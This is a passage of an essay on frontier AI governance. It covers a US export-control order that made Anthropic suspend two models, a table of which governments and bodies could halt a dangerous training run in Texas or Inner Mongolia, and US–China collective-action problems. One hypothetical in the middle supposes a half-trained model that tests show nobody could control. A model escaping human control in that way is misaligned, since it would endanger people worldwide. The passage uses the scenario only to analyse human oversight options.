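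Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order behind the suspension the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order qualifies Chesterman's claim that companies take the most consequential decisions, because they can do so only while the US government lets them. Officials had no law written for the purpose, but they made Anthropic withdraw a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company complied even though it thought the order was mistaken. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but British customers lost access along with everyone else, and their government had no vote on the decision.

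But the order only stopped people from using two finished models. Anthropic kept both and could still sell its other models and train new ones.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This would also make American promises more credible abroad, because a foreign government has little reason to rely on a power that officials can use one evening and give up less than three weeks later.

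### Who could stop a dangerous training run

Suppose an American company is one month into a three-month training run in Texas, and tests of the half-trained model suggest that nobody will be able to control it. A Chinese company has started a similar run in Inner Mongolia. These are the main parties that might stop them:

| | The run in Texas | The run in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| **The company's own leaders** | Can stop it at once | Can stop it at once |
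| **The US government** | Could probably stop it by emergency order, though a court might object | Can withhold chips for later runs, ask, threaten, sabotage or attack |
| **The Chinese government** | Can ask, threaten, sabotage or attack | Can order the company to stop |
| **The European Union** | Can keep the finished model off its market | Can keep the finished model off its market |
| **The UN Security Council** | Could order a halt, but the United States has a veto | Could order a halt, but China has a veto |

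In Texas, the company's leaders are best placed to act, and they would probably see the test results first. Engineers could refuse to continue, and if another firm owns the data centre, it might be able to cut off the run under its contract. The federal government has less power to intervene than its power over Fable 5 suggests, because no federal law lets an agency stop a training run just for being dangerous. The Commerce Department could bar foreign engineers from working on the model. This would badly disrupt a laboratory that employs many of them, but the American engineers could continue.

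The president could claim wider emergency powers, as Truman did in April 1952 when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. Even an unlawful order could stop a training run for a while, because a company that obeyed it while going to court might lose most of its three months. If the company defied the order instead, it might finish training before the judges decided.

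The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020 its regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest share sale in history. But officials would first have to learn about the tests and then decide that the danger mattered more than catching up with the Americans.

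What a government can do about a run in another country depends largely on where the chips are. If the Chinese company were renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Washington could press the data centre's owner to cut the company off, perhaps within days. It could not do this with chips already in Inner Mongolia, and withholding new ones would only affect later runs. China could similarly restrict exports of the rare metals that chipmakers need, but this would not stop a data centre already running in Texas. In either case, the government would have to choose between persuasion and some form of attack, which is dangerous between nuclear powers. Brazil or Nigeria could do little except protest, although their people would be in just as much danger.

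Stopping only one of the runs might not help for long, because the other company could soon finish its own. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to act together. In principle they could do so quickly, because each could probably halt the run in its own territory and they now have a channel to arrange it. But they would have to agree that the test results were alarming, and each would want proof that the other had stopped. A satellite might show that a data centre was still drawing power, but not whether it was training the dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

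So the two governments may be able to jointly control frontier training, but they haven't done so. Their agreements so far concern talking, reporting accidents and keeping humans involved in war, and none of them limits what a company may train.

### Companies that already have a sovereign

No single authority controls frontier AI worldwide, but American companies are all subject to the US government. If each company would slow down provided its rivals did too, the government could assure them of this by penalising any that raced ahead. The companies would struggle to do this on their own, partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. In September 2026 several of their leaders asked for a slowdown, and the president refused.

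International anarchy explains part of this. Garekar reports that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and a government with that view may think that slowing its own companies would hand the lead to a rival. On this explanation, states face the same collective action problem that a sovereign could solve among companies, but they have no sovereign above them to solve it. A verified agreement with China would then remove the main objection to slowing down.

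But Trump also said that the warnings were exaggerated. If he believes that, he might refuse a slowdown even if China offered to join one, or if he governed the whole world and had no rival to fear. His statements don't show whether rivalry or doubt about the danger matters more to him, and he may not have had to decide. A world authority would remove the rivalry, but whoever ran it could also be wrong about the danger, and no other government could stop them.
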